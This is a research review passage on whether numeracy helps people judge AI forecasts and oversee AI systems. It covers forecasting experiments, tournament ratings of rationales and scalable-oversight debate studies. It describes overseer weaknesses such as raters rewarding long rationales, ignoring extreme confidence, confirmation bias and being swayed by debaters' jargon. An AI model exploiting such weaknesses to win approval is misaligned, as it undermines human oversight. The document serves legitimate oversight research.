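Language models offer a different kind of help because forecasters can ask them questions. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on a given day. Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow good forecasting practice, and others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. Errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant,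 and 28% smaller with the biased one, than in the control group.

Schoenegger and colleagues expected less skilled forecasters to gain more from an assistant, as less skilled workers had in several studies of other jobs. They found no difference, but their estimate was so imprecise that the skilled half could have gained anywhere from under half as much as the others to over one and a half times as much. The test of skill was also weak. It used three events, and in the control group the people classed as skilled did not do significantly better than the others on the main questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an assistant can make up for low skill.

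One of the study's six questions, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, confused many participants and distorted the averages. Without it, people with the biased assistant had smaller individual errors than the control group (0.47 against 0.67), but the error of their median forecast was nearly twice the control group's (0.28 against 0.15). The averaging formula predicts this pattern when everyone consults the same biased source, because individual spread falls while shared bias rises. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the result reverses when all six questions are included, so it is only weak evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) similarly warns that careless use of AI advice may undermine the benefits of human diversity.

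### A recent pilot with stronger models

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tried the same idea in a small pilot with newer models. The 77 participants forecast events traded on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and 42 of them had access to one of four models. Afterwards, Ming sorted these 42 by how they had used the model. The table multiplies Brier scores by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

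| Forecasters | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models without people | | 5.5 |
| The market | | 3.5 |

The 42 assisted forecasters averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people working alone and far worse than the models alone. Most would have done better by copying the model exactly.

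Of the results in these studies, Ming's on ability comes closest to supporting the group view directly. Among people without AI, higher cognitive ability went with lower error, at a correlation of about −0.45. Among people with AI, the correlation was −0.10 and not statistically significant. Machine help may therefore weaken the link between ability and accuracy. However, the nine most successful assisted forecasters scored well above the other assisted ones on cognitive ability, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation so close to zero. They differed even more in curiosity and intellectual humility. These findings are all tentative because the groups had only nine people and were formed after the fact.

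Neither Ming nor Schoenegger and colleagues report a numeracy test. The three forecasting studies have conflicting results on whether machine help favours the less skilled, and it is still unknown how much such help could make up for low numeracy in particular.

### When nobody has the answers

In all three forecasting studies, events later showed who was right. Much of what overseers of advanced AI have to judge has no such check, including whether a line of safety research is worth pursuing. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the researchers' scores to test how well models make this kind of judgment. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. As of August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, while the researchers' own accuracy was an estimated 77%.

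That 77% applies to clear cases. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before filtering and discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. With so few pairs, the model's 60% is also only narrowly above chance. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the online forum LessWrong objected that both people and models might do better with more resources, since people had about ten minutes per proposal and models could not search the web.

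The models systematically gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Every overseer who relied on such a model would inherit the same bias.

### Someone still has to judge the helper

One objection to machine help is that an overseer has to know when to accept it. Suppose an expert is right on 77% of pairs, a model is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 45% of pairs, and the expert will be right in 69% of those disagreements. The expert should therefore keep their own answer every time and use the model only to find pairs that deserve a second look. An overseer who is right on 55% of pairs should instead follow the model whenever they disagree.

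To choose between these policies, overseers need to estimate both the model's accuracy and their own, and people are poor at estimating their own. Winman and colleagues' Swedish participants were right about two-thirds of the time but guessed that they were right about half the time. An overseer who made the same mistake would defer to a model that is right 60% of the time and lose accuracy. The more numerate participants guessed no better, so hiring more numerate overseers might not solve this problem.

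Supporters of the group view can reply that individual overseers need not make this decision, because a developer could measure the accuracy of both and set one rule for everyone. Elasky and colleagues recommend this kind of check before anyone uses debate to produce rewards. But the check requires questions with known answers. Programming problems have them, but for safety proposals the nearest substitute is the opinion of experts whose first judgments barely agreed.

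## Whether numerate people judge forecasts better

Forecasts are useful for testing whether numeracy affects judgment, because later events show how accurate they were. But making a good forecast and recognizing one are different skills. A forecaster gathers evidence and turns it into a probability, while an overseer usually receives a probability from a model, often with a written rationale, and has to decide how far to rely on it. The evidence on how well people recognize good forecasts comes from forecasting tournaments and psychology experiments with invented forecasts, not from AI oversight.

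Making forecasts and judging them are overlapping skills, since a good forecaster can judge a forecast by comparing it with their own. But this takes as much work as forecasting from scratch, and it stops working when the model knows more about the subject than the overseer does. An overseer can also look for faults, such as a rationale that doesn't account for the base rate, or a probability of 45% for an event described as very unlikely. Spotting these faults requires less knowledge of the subject but still some understanding of probability.

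### How little one outcome reveals

A 20% forecast can be exactly right even if the event happens, just as the 70% forecast for the bill could have been good even though the bill failed. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better) of three forecasts for an event whose true chance is 20%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens (1 in 5) | Score if it doesn't (4 in 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
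| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When an event with a 20% chance happens, the correct forecast of 20% gets a worse score than a forecast of 30% or 50%. The effect of luck shrinks over many questions, but slowly. A forecaster who correctly says 20% each time needs about 30 independent questions of this kind to have a 98% chance of being ahead of one who says 50%, and about 250 to have the same chance against one who says 30%.

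If an overseer gets feedback on one forecast at a time, that feedback will therefore mostly reflect luck. Luck also limits how strongly people's ratings of forecasts can correlate with outcomes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark from a forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next season, but at only 0.13 with the accuracy of any single forecast they made in that next season. Even if someone judges single forecasts well, their ratings will correlate only weakly with outcomes.

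### The stated probability and the story around it

An overseer who reads a forecast with a rationale can rely on the number, the rationale or both. Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009), in *The use of narrative evidence and explicit likelihood by decisionmakers*, studied how this choice depends on numeracy. The forecasts were imitation intelligence reports, about a page long, warning of a terrorist attack on an American city. Dieckmann's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (2007), describes the experiments in more detail.

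The story alone did not indicate a clear probability. In a pilot, 17 graduate students read the reports without a stated probability and gave the range of probabilities they found reasonable. Some ranges ran from 20% to 70%, and others from 0% to 0.01%.

The first main experiment had 305 participants from around Eugene, Oregon. Each read one report that gave the chance of an attack as 5% or 20%, or as a verbal phrase with roughly the same meaning. Half saw only a short summary with this likelihood, and half also read the evidence. All of them then rated the risk from 0 to 10.

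| What participants read | Lower likelihood | Higher likelihood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 4.08 | 5.04 | 0.96 |
| Summary and evidence | 4.99 | 5.28 | 0.29 |

On average, adding the evidence raised perceived risk about as much as quadrupling the probability did. The probability also seemed to matter less when people had a story to read, but each group had about 75 people, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.29 could be due to chance.

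Without the story, both more and less numerate people generally rated the higher likelihood as riskier, except for less numerate people who saw a percentage with a range around it. With the story, the ratings became erratic. Less numerate people who read the verbal version even rated "highly unlikely" as riskier than "fairly unlikely". Each average comes from only 8 to 12 people, so no single average is strong evidence. But the published paper reaches the same general conclusion, that people at all levels of numeracy can use a simple probability when it stands alone.

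Less numerate people also rated the report as more useful and the analyst as more knowledgeable and trustworthy, an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.26. Including the evidence raised the same ratings by a similar amount (0.23), whatever the stated probability. A rationale might likewise make an AI forecast look better, whether or not its number is right.

The second experiment was more sensitive, because each of the 87 participants read four reports. All the participants had degrees, and most were graduate or law students. The reports covered different targets, and all included evidence. One gave no probability of attack, and the others gave 1%, 5% and 10%. Dieckmann matched the probabilities to the targets at random. Participants estimated the chance of each attack on a scale from 0 to 100%, and later rated how credible and coherent the evidence had seemed.

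Few participants adopted the stated figure. Their average estimates for the three reports were 22%, 24% and 26%. A minority of very high answers inflated these averages, which were about 5%, 7% and 15% on a measure that gives extreme answers less weight. Only 39% of participants gave estimates that rose consistently with the stated probability. When Dieckmann compared just the 1% and 10% reports, 68% of participants gave the 10% report a higher estimate.

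The table shows how the influence of the number and the story varied with readers' numeracy. Its figures are approximate increases in a reader's estimate, converted from Dieckmann's logarithmic results. The first column of results assumes that the published slopes cover the whole increase from 1% to 10%, as other coefficients in the dissertation imply.

| Reader's numeracy within the group | Increase when the stated chance goes from 1% to 10% | Increase per extra point for the evidence (0–10 scale) |
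|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 9% | 21% |
| Median | 61% | 14% |
| 75th percentile | 96% | 10% |

When the stated probability rose tenfold, readers at the 75th percentile of numeracy roughly doubled their estimates, while those at the 25th percentile hardly changed theirs. The less numerate readers responded about twice as strongly as the more numerate ones to the quality of the story. Numeracy had a larger standardized effect on how much readers used the stated probability (0.56) than on how much they used the story (0.22).

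Even the less numerate readers in this group were fairly good with numbers. The group averaged 12.3 out of 15 on the numeracy test, compared with 9.7 for the Oregon residents in the first experiment. *Numeracy and risk perception*, a set of slides by Peters, lists 58 participants for the published version of the experiment. These were probably the two-thirds of the 87 who saw a single figure rather than a range.

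The experiments show that more numerate people make more use of a stated probability, but not whether this makes their judgments more accurate, because the attacks were invented and the probabilities were random. Relying on a stated probability helps if it is accurate. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in forecasts that come true 60% of the time. A reader who adopts its figure will have an average Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 of a reader who always says 50%. With such a model, more numerate readers could do worse than less numerate ones.

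An overseer is supposed to ask whether the evidence supports the number, and a weak argument is a reason to doubt a confident forecast. But it would be worrying if an overseer responded to a good story without noticing whether the forecast was 1% or 10%, and the less numerate readers came close to doing this.

### Trusting a probability or a recommendation

Peters concludes in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* that emotion, mood, and trust or distrust in experts influence less numerate people's decisions more than those of numerate people. So even if less numerate people make little use of numbers, telling them what to do instead may work less well when they distrust the person advising them.

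Bolton, Katok and Stangl (2022), in *Failures in the communication of risk*, reported an experiment where people could act to prevent a loss. Some participants learned the probability of the loss, and others got a recommendation about what to do. Participants were more likely to act when they learned the probability, even if they had low numeracy, though more numerate people used it somewhat more effectively. Distrust weakened the effect of recommendations more than that of probabilities, especially among the less numerate.

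The result partly agrees with Grounds's experiments on road salt, in which people trusted a forecast more when it included a probability. In Grounds's experiments, however, people did best when they got both a probability and advice. Both sets of experiments measured how well people acted on the information they got, not whether they could tell a good forecast from a bad one.

Less numerate people were more trusting in Dieckmann's first experiment but more distrustful of recommendations in Bolton and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Dieckmann's readers had nothing at stake when they rated the report, while Bolton's participants had to decide whether to follow the advice. If an overseer's situation is closer to the second, the overseers who find probabilities hardest to use may be the most distrustful of a model that only recommends approving or blocking an action. Distrust can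 be useful in oversight, but only if it falls mainly on bad recommendations.

### What tournament raters rewarded

The tournament that Karvetski and colleagues analysed provides many more judgments, along with real outcomes. In its final season, forecasters on a parallel platform rated the usefulness of selected rationales from 1 to 5. They had a rubric, based on the tournament's training, that listed what to look for, such as comparisons with similar past cases, the use of statistics, and attention to rare events. The raters had already made their own forecasts on the same questions, and they saw each rationale without the probability it supported.

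Study 3 of the paper covers 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales on 87 yes-or-no questions. The researchers compared each forecast's Brier score with the score of the median of up to 11 forecasts other people had just made, so that people weren't rewarded for choosing easy questions.

OpenAI's GPT-4o also scored every rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as use of past data, confirmation bias and extreme confidence. A formula fitted to the three earlier seasons then combined those scores into one. Study 4 applied the same approach to newer forecasts. The table shows how strongly people's average ratings and the machine scores correlated with accuracy.

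| Study | What the scores had to predict | Human ratings | Machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3 | Accuracy of a single forecast | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Study 3 | Accuracy of a forecaster | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Study 4 | Accuracy of a single forecast | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Study 4 | Accuracy of a forecaster | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In Study 3, the human ratings barely predicted the accuracy of single forecasts. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.07, about half the 0.13 for a forecaster's record from the previous season, so luck alone does not explain the low correlation. The ratings did help to identify the worst forecasts. Accuracy rose with the ratings within the lowest third but hardly differed within the middle and top thirds.

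Disagreement among raters doesn't explain the weak result either. Ratings from pairs of raters who had rated many of the same rationales correlated at only 0.33 on average, but each rationale had about 11 ratings. If 0.33 is typical, averaging 11 ratings would remove most of the individual noise and give a reliability of about 0.84. On the same assumption, a single rater's ratings would correlate with accuracy at only about 0.04.

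Averaging doesn't remove the raters' shared preference for long rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating and at −0.03 with the forecast's accuracy. When Karvetski and colleagues considered all the patterns together, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, but it had almost no effect on the ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score long rationales higher and to barely penalise extreme confidence.

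The raters recognized many signs of good reasoning. They rightly preferred concrete, factual rationales and marked down those based on gut feeling. Their mistakes came mostly from misjudging how much each sign mattered. An overseer who can list the signs of a good forecast may still not know which ones matter most, and a general numeracy test doesn't measure that knowledge.

### An uneven comparison

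The comparison in Study 3 gave GPT-4o advantages over the raters. GPT-4o's instructions included the forecaster's probability, which the raters never saw. They therefore could not check whether the rationale agreed with the probability, the pattern with the most weight in the formula for single forecasts fitted to the full tournament. The researchers also fitted the formula to accuracy, whereas the raters followed a rubric about usefulness, and GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of some of the events.

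Study 4 removed the last of these advantages. Its 24 questions resolved in the summer of 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. For each quantity, forecasters gave a middle estimate and a range instead of a probability. Other participants rated how much the rationales helped them update their own forecasts. The sample included 42,809 rationales, and the researchers applied the formula from the earlier tournament without refitting it.

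This time, people did slightly better than the machine on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16). Karvetski and colleagues conclude that the result of this comparison depends on the setting. The questions, the forecasters, the form of the forecasts and the instructions to raters had all changed, so it isn't clear which change made the difference.

The machine identified good forecasters better than the human raters did in both studies. The difference just missed statistical significance in Study 3, which had 141 forecasters, but was clear in Study 4, which had 2,221. Rationale length may be part of the reason. It was the strongest correlate of the human ratings in Study 4 (0.53), so a forecaster's average rating may partly measure how much they write. In the full tournament sample, forecasters who wrote more were somewhat more accurate (0.24), though length is almost no help in deciding which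 of a person's forecasts to believe. The link between length and a forecaster's accuracy may be why the hybrid forecasting system that Benjamin and colleagues describe gained from giving more weight to people who wrote longer rationales.

For oversight, the difference between the table's rows matters more than the comparison between people and machines. Human ratings averaged over at least ten rationales from the same forecaster predicted that forecaster's accuracy moderately well. Raters could therefore help a developer work out which of several models forecasts best, even though their verdict on any one forecast would be unreliable. This assumes that ratings of models' rationales predict accuracy the way ratings of people's do. They may not, since a model can write at length and cite facts with no effort.

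Karvetski and colleagues do not analyse the raters' numeracy, so their results cannot show whether more numerate raters did better. The raters in Study 3 were active forecasters and were probably more comfortable with probability than most people. If so, their weak performance suggests that skill with numbers isn't enough to recognize a good forecast from its rationale alone. If the raters also took the cognitive tests the tournament used to study forecasting skill, a reanalysis might show whether the more numerate ones did better.

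### A direct test with AI forecasts

To test whether numerate people oversee AI forecasts better, researchers would need to give raters the combined Berlin and Schwartz numeracy test, then have them score AI forecasts on questions that resolve later. For each question, raters would make their own forecast, then read the model's forecast, score its quality and state a final probability. Their first forecast would measure how well they forecast unaided, while the score and final probability would measure how well they judge someone else's forecast. Researchers could then see whether numeracy helps with one, both or neither.

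For the same forecast, some raters should see only the probability, some only the rationale, and some both. The tournament couldn't compare these because its raters never saw the probabilities. The rationale should also have a short and a long version with the same content, to measure how much raters reward length.

Some of the probabilities should be deliberately overconfident. Doubling the log-odds of well-calibrated forecasts would make them too extreme, turning 70% into about 84% and 30% into about 16%. Dieckmann's results suggest that more numerate raters would move their own estimates further towards the stated probability, which would make those estimates more accurate with the calibrated forecasts and less accurate with the exaggerated ones. If numeracy also improves judgment, these raters should give the exaggerated forecasts lower scores, at least once they know the model's record.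 If raters simply like confident answers, even numerate raters would give the exaggerated forecasts higher scores.

The experiment would have to be large because luck affects how accurate a single forecast turns out to be. If more numerate raters' scores correlated with single-forecast accuracy at 0.10 and less numerate raters' scores at 0.04, researchers would need about 4,400 independent judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Judgments of the same question are not independent, because they share one outcome, so having thousands of people rate a few dozen questions would not be enough.

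Comparing calibrated probabilities with exaggerated ones requires far fewer questions. The model's past record shows which version is better on average, so the researchers can check whether raters prefer that version without waiting to see how the events turn out.

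## Whether numeracy predicts success in scalable-oversight experiments

Scalable oversight aims to let a weaker judge check the work of a more capable system. Researchers test it by giving people hard questions and an AI system's help, then counting how often they answer correctly. Numeracy could plausibly matter, because judges have to weigh conflicting evidence and usually state how sure they are as a number. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave their judges a numeracy test. More numerate judges were somewhat more accurate, but numeracy did not predict any outcome in the regression models. The researchers had designed the experiment to answer other questions, and each judge answered too few items to settle whether numeracy matters.

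### Judging with a fallible chatbot

Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that very few people know.

Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the factual questions from that experiment and found that participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. The team suspects that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model. That strategy will stop helping once models can correctly answer every question their judges can.

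The judges first gave a probability for each answer unaided. They then questioned GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, and gave a second probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked it the questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each judge's four correctly. Half of the judges also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

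Judges' average accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always adopting the model's answer. Judges who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the groups' gains did not differ significantly. Reading both arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong.

Judges gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model's replies during the conversation supported the right answer anyway. In 40 others, judges noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. But an overall accuracy of 71% implies that judges also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, so doubting the model lowered their accuracy overall.

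### The link with numeracy

After the main task, the judges took the combined Berlin and Schwartz test. Their scores correlated with accuracy at 0.25 (95% interval about 0.11 to 0.38). The paper doesn't specify whether accuracy was measured before or after the conversation with the model.

A correlation of 0.25 means that numeracy accounts for only about 6% of the variance in accuracy, but most of the variance in a score out of four is luck, which no trait can explain. If the scores had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, as luck plus modest differences in skill would produce, judges one standard deviation above average in numeracy would be about 12 points more accurate than those one below. A gap of that size would matter to a developer, if it is real. The interval for the correlation corresponds to a gap of between 5 and 18 points.

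The regressions by Recchia and colleagues give reason to doubt that numeracy predicts success. Their planned models included numeracy, a cognitive reflection test, the topic, and the identity of each judge and question. Numeracy was not a significant predictor in any of them, but the models of accuracy failed to converge, meaning that the software found no stable estimates, so those models provide no evidence either way. Numeracy was also not a significant predictor when the researchers added it, along with a test of logical reasoning, to simpler models of the same outcomes.

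These results are hard to reconcile. The logic test correlated at 0.15 with accuracy and 0.30 with numeracy, so controlling for it would lower the correlation between numeracy and accuracy only from 0.25 to about 0.22, which would still be significant with 192 people. One possible explanation is that the simpler models of accuracy combined answers from before and after the conversation. If numeracy helped at only one of those points, combining them would roughly halve its apparent effect, possibly enough to make it non-significant.

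If the link is real, it could have several causes. Numeracy did not predict how far judges moved towards the model's answer, which is evidence against the explanation that numerate judges did better by deferring more, although deferring was the better policy here. Accuracy did not correlate with the cognitive reflection test or a long logic puzzle, as it should have if careless participants had done badly on everything. This version of the reflection test uses trick questions that need almost no arithmetic, so the pattern slightly favours Sinayev and Peters's view that calculation matters more than resisting tempting answers.

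On all four topics, judges had to reason about probabilities only when they stated their own confidence. The study therefore can't show whether numeracy helps a judge decide if a model's estimate of risk is right. Any link between numeracy and success on questions about surgery and contract law would more likely come from general reasoning ability, which Recchia and colleagues measured only in part.

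### What four questions reveal about a judge

A judge who answers three questions out of four correctly may be good, or poor and lucky. Psychologists express this problem as reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance in skill / (variance in skill + variance from luck)

Suppose judges would average 71% over a very long test, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between judges. The variance in skill is then 0.1², or 0.01. With four equally hard questions, the variance from luck is (0.71 × 0.29 − 0.01) / 4, or about 0.049. The total variance is therefore about 0.059, and the reliability is 0.01 / 0.059, or about 0.17.

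Low reliability weakens every correlation. Even a trait perfectly correlated with judges' skill would correlate with their four-question scores at only √0.17, or 0.41. An observed correlation of 0.25 between numeracy and those scores would then imply a correlation of 0.61 between numeracy and skill. These figures depend heavily on how much judges differ in skill, which nobody knows.

| Standard deviation of skill | Reliability of four questions | Highest possible correlation | Correlation with skill implied by 0.25 |
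|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.05 | 0.22 | impossible (above 1) |
| 10 points | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 15 points | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The figures in the last column are already higher than most correlations between numeracy and judgment in general psychology, and correcting for errors in the numeracy test as well would raise them further. Chance may therefore have inflated the observed correlation. At the lower end of its interval, 0.11, the implied correlation in the middle row would be 0.27, which is more plausible.

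The design provides even less information about the ability to catch errors, the skill that matters most in oversight. Each judge saw only one question that the model had got wrong, so the researchers had one success or failure per person to measure this by. The other three questions mostly measured willingness to accept a right answer.

### When research makes judges surer of a wrong answer

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave each judge many more questions. They paid 106 freelancers in the UK $17.50 for each of 48 questions on similar topics. For each one, the judges read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the judges also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had suggested. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so the list didn't help.

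Judges became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group of judges who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They suggest that judges became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any claim in it.

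One of the questions shows how that could happen. Judges had to choose which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in one word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Much of its explanation covered phrases the sentences shared. A judge who looked up the words for "at the funeral" and found them correct would have learned nothing about which sentence to choose.

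Bayes' rule makes the point in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the answer is right / chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

Suppose a judge thinks GPT-4's answer is 75% likely to be right, or odds of 3 to 1. The judge then finds that a supporting claim is true, as it would be in 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The odds rise to 3 × 0.9/0.8, or about 3.4 to 1, and the probability to 77%. A judge who ignores how often wrong answers also contain true claims will raise the probability much further. The Berlin test's mushroom problem requires the same comparison, so numeracy might protect judges from this mistake. But Recchia and colleagues report no numeracy scores for the second study.

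Even with those scores, the researchers might have found no link between numeracy and accuracy. The judges' accuracy over 48 questions had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the group, and chance alone would produce about 6. Once they had GPT-4's answer, the judges apparently hardly differed in skill, so there was little for numeracy to predict. A separate group of ten people did the same research without any AI answer. Their average accuracy was also 73%, but the standard deviation was 12 points. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted judges, and two others scored lower than nearly all of the assisted judges.

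Ten people are too few to prove much, and the researchers did not assign them to that condition at random. The contrast fits the argument that machine help makes individual skill less important. But here the help seems to have moved everyone's accuracy towards the model's, which may have made the best judges less accurate.

### How well debate judges know when they are right

Experiments on debate have mostly compared protocols rather than judges. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped people more than consultancy did when the advisers could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Consultancy uses a single adviser, who in most such experiments argues for the right answer only half the time.

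During training for the experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges saw a score that rewarded well-calibrated confidence. They found it confusing, and many wrongly thought that the best strategy was always to claim maximum confidence. A judge who is right 70% of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.30 by always claiming 100% confidence and 0.21 by always claiming 70% (lower is better). The researchers removed the score and had every judge play a calibration game before the main experiment. If many judges misunderstand the scoring rule, their stated confidence will reflect that misunderstanding as well as what they believe.

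*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest figures on calibration. The researchers chose judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them assess factual claims about the disease, such as that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the advisers. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

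The last column of the table shows the Brier score that someone with the same accuracy would get by always stating that accuracy as their confidence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

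Before either procedure, the judges scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Debate made their score slightly better than 0.25, while consultancy made it much worse. Over half of the improvement after debate came from higher accuracy, since the score they would have got with constant confidence fell by 0.023, out of a total fall of 0.041. The rest came from confidence that fitted their answers better. Accuracy hardly changed after consultancy, so nearly all of the worsening came from misplaced confidence.

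In every row, the judges would have scored better by stating their average accuracy as their confidence in every claim, so varying their confidence from one claim to the next worsened their scores overall. After both procedures, overconfidence was greatest among judges who were more than 80% confident.

Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges at random, which weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for debate, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice by then. Their scores before debate were about the same as those before consultancy, so they did not start out more accurate, but they may have been better at learning from an argument.

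The judges also may not have treated the 0-to-100 confidence scale as a probability scale. Someone who has picked one of two answers should be at least 50% sure of it, yet enough judges gave ratings of 40 or lower for Rahman and colleagues to analyse them as a group. If a judge gives a rating of 20 to mean "not very sure" and turns out to be right, the Brier score is 0.64, the same as if the judge had thought the other answer 80% likely. Less numerate judges might well make this mistake more often. A study that used such a scale could then find that numeracy predicts calibration when it only predicts how people read the scale.

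Carro and colleagues assigned each of their 507 human judges to a single session. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it close to 50%. Judges who had read debates were right in 61% of their verdicts, and in 75% of those they gave with confidence ratings of 85 or more. Their confidence was therefore a fairly good guide to which verdicts were right, but the most confident judges were still overconfident if they meant their ratings as probabilities. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a device such as needless jargon to seem more convincing. The 88 judges who correctly identified the side that used the device chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

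Numeracy might explain these differences between judges, but none of the four debate papers reports a numeracy score. Recchia and colleagues' first study is the only known scalable-oversight experiment that tested judges' numeracy, and no known experiment required judges to assess claims about probability. The closest substitute is Marusich and colleagues' public data on people who received GPT-4o's predictions and took a risk literacy test, but those people were using AI advice, not taking part in an oversight protocol.

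### How large an experiment would have to be

Researchers have chosen their sample sizes to compare protocols. Recchia and colleagues wanted enough judges to detect a small difference between assisted people and the model alone. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 judges to detect a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and judges' prior beliefs. Neither calculation covers differences between individual judges, which are harder to detect because estimates of each person's skill are so uncertain.

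The correlation that an experiment can expect to observe is:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of numeracy test)

The table shows how many judges an experiment would need for an 80% chance of detecting a link at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that judges average 70%, that their skill has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the combined numeracy test has a reliability of 0.7. The four-question Berlin test has a reliability of 0.59, which implies roughly 0.7 for seven similar questions.

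| Questions per judge | Reliability of accuracy scores | Judges needed if the true correlation is 0.3 | Judges needed if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2,600 | 5,900 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 750 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 250 | 560 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 190 | 420 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 160 | 350 |

An experiment with 192 judges and four questions per judge would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. We should therefore expect a non-significant result from a study of that size even if numeracy matters.

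An experiment with 420 judges and 40 questions each should be enough. If the observed correlation were zero, the 95% interval would rule out a true correlation above about 0.14. Recchia and colleagues' first study took about seven minutes per question, plus 36 minutes for instructions and tests. At that pace, the experiment would take about 2,200 hours of judges' time and, at the rate they paid, cost roughly £37,000. Each judge would work for more than five hours, so the researchers would have to spread the questions over several sessions.

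Half of the questions should be about probability, such as whether to accept a model's claim that a flagged output is 90% likely to be harmful, or that a table shows a safety measure reducing failures. The other half could be on law or medicine. If numeracy predicts accuracy only on the probability questions, developers would need numerate judges only for that kind of work. If it predicts accuracy equally on both halves, the numeracy test is probably measuring general ability. With 420 judges, the experiment could distinguish a true correlation between numeracy and accuracy of 0.4 on one half from 0.1 on the other, assuming that skill on the two halves correlates at about 0.5. Distinguishing 0.3 from 0.1 would take about 820 judges.

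The model should be wrong on half of the questions of each kind, and the judges should know this. A judge who accepts everything would then score 50%, and the researchers would have 20 chances to see whether each judge catches an error. This design is less realistic than using a model that is usually right, but it prevents deference from hiding differences in skill, as deference may have done in Recchia and colleagues' second study. The model should also express the same confidence in every answer, so that a dislike of hedging doesn't affect the results.

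Judges should state their confidence on a scale from 50% to 100% and be told that 50% means a guess. They should take the numeracy test on a different day from the main task, because a judge who was tired or careless that day could do badly on both. They should also take a test of fluid intelligence and report their education, so that researchers can separate numeracy from general ability. A pilot with about 50 judges could check whether skill really varies by 10 points. If it varies by only 5, a judge's score on 40 questions would have a reliability of about 0.33, and the full experiment would need about 840 judges to detect a correlation of 0.2.

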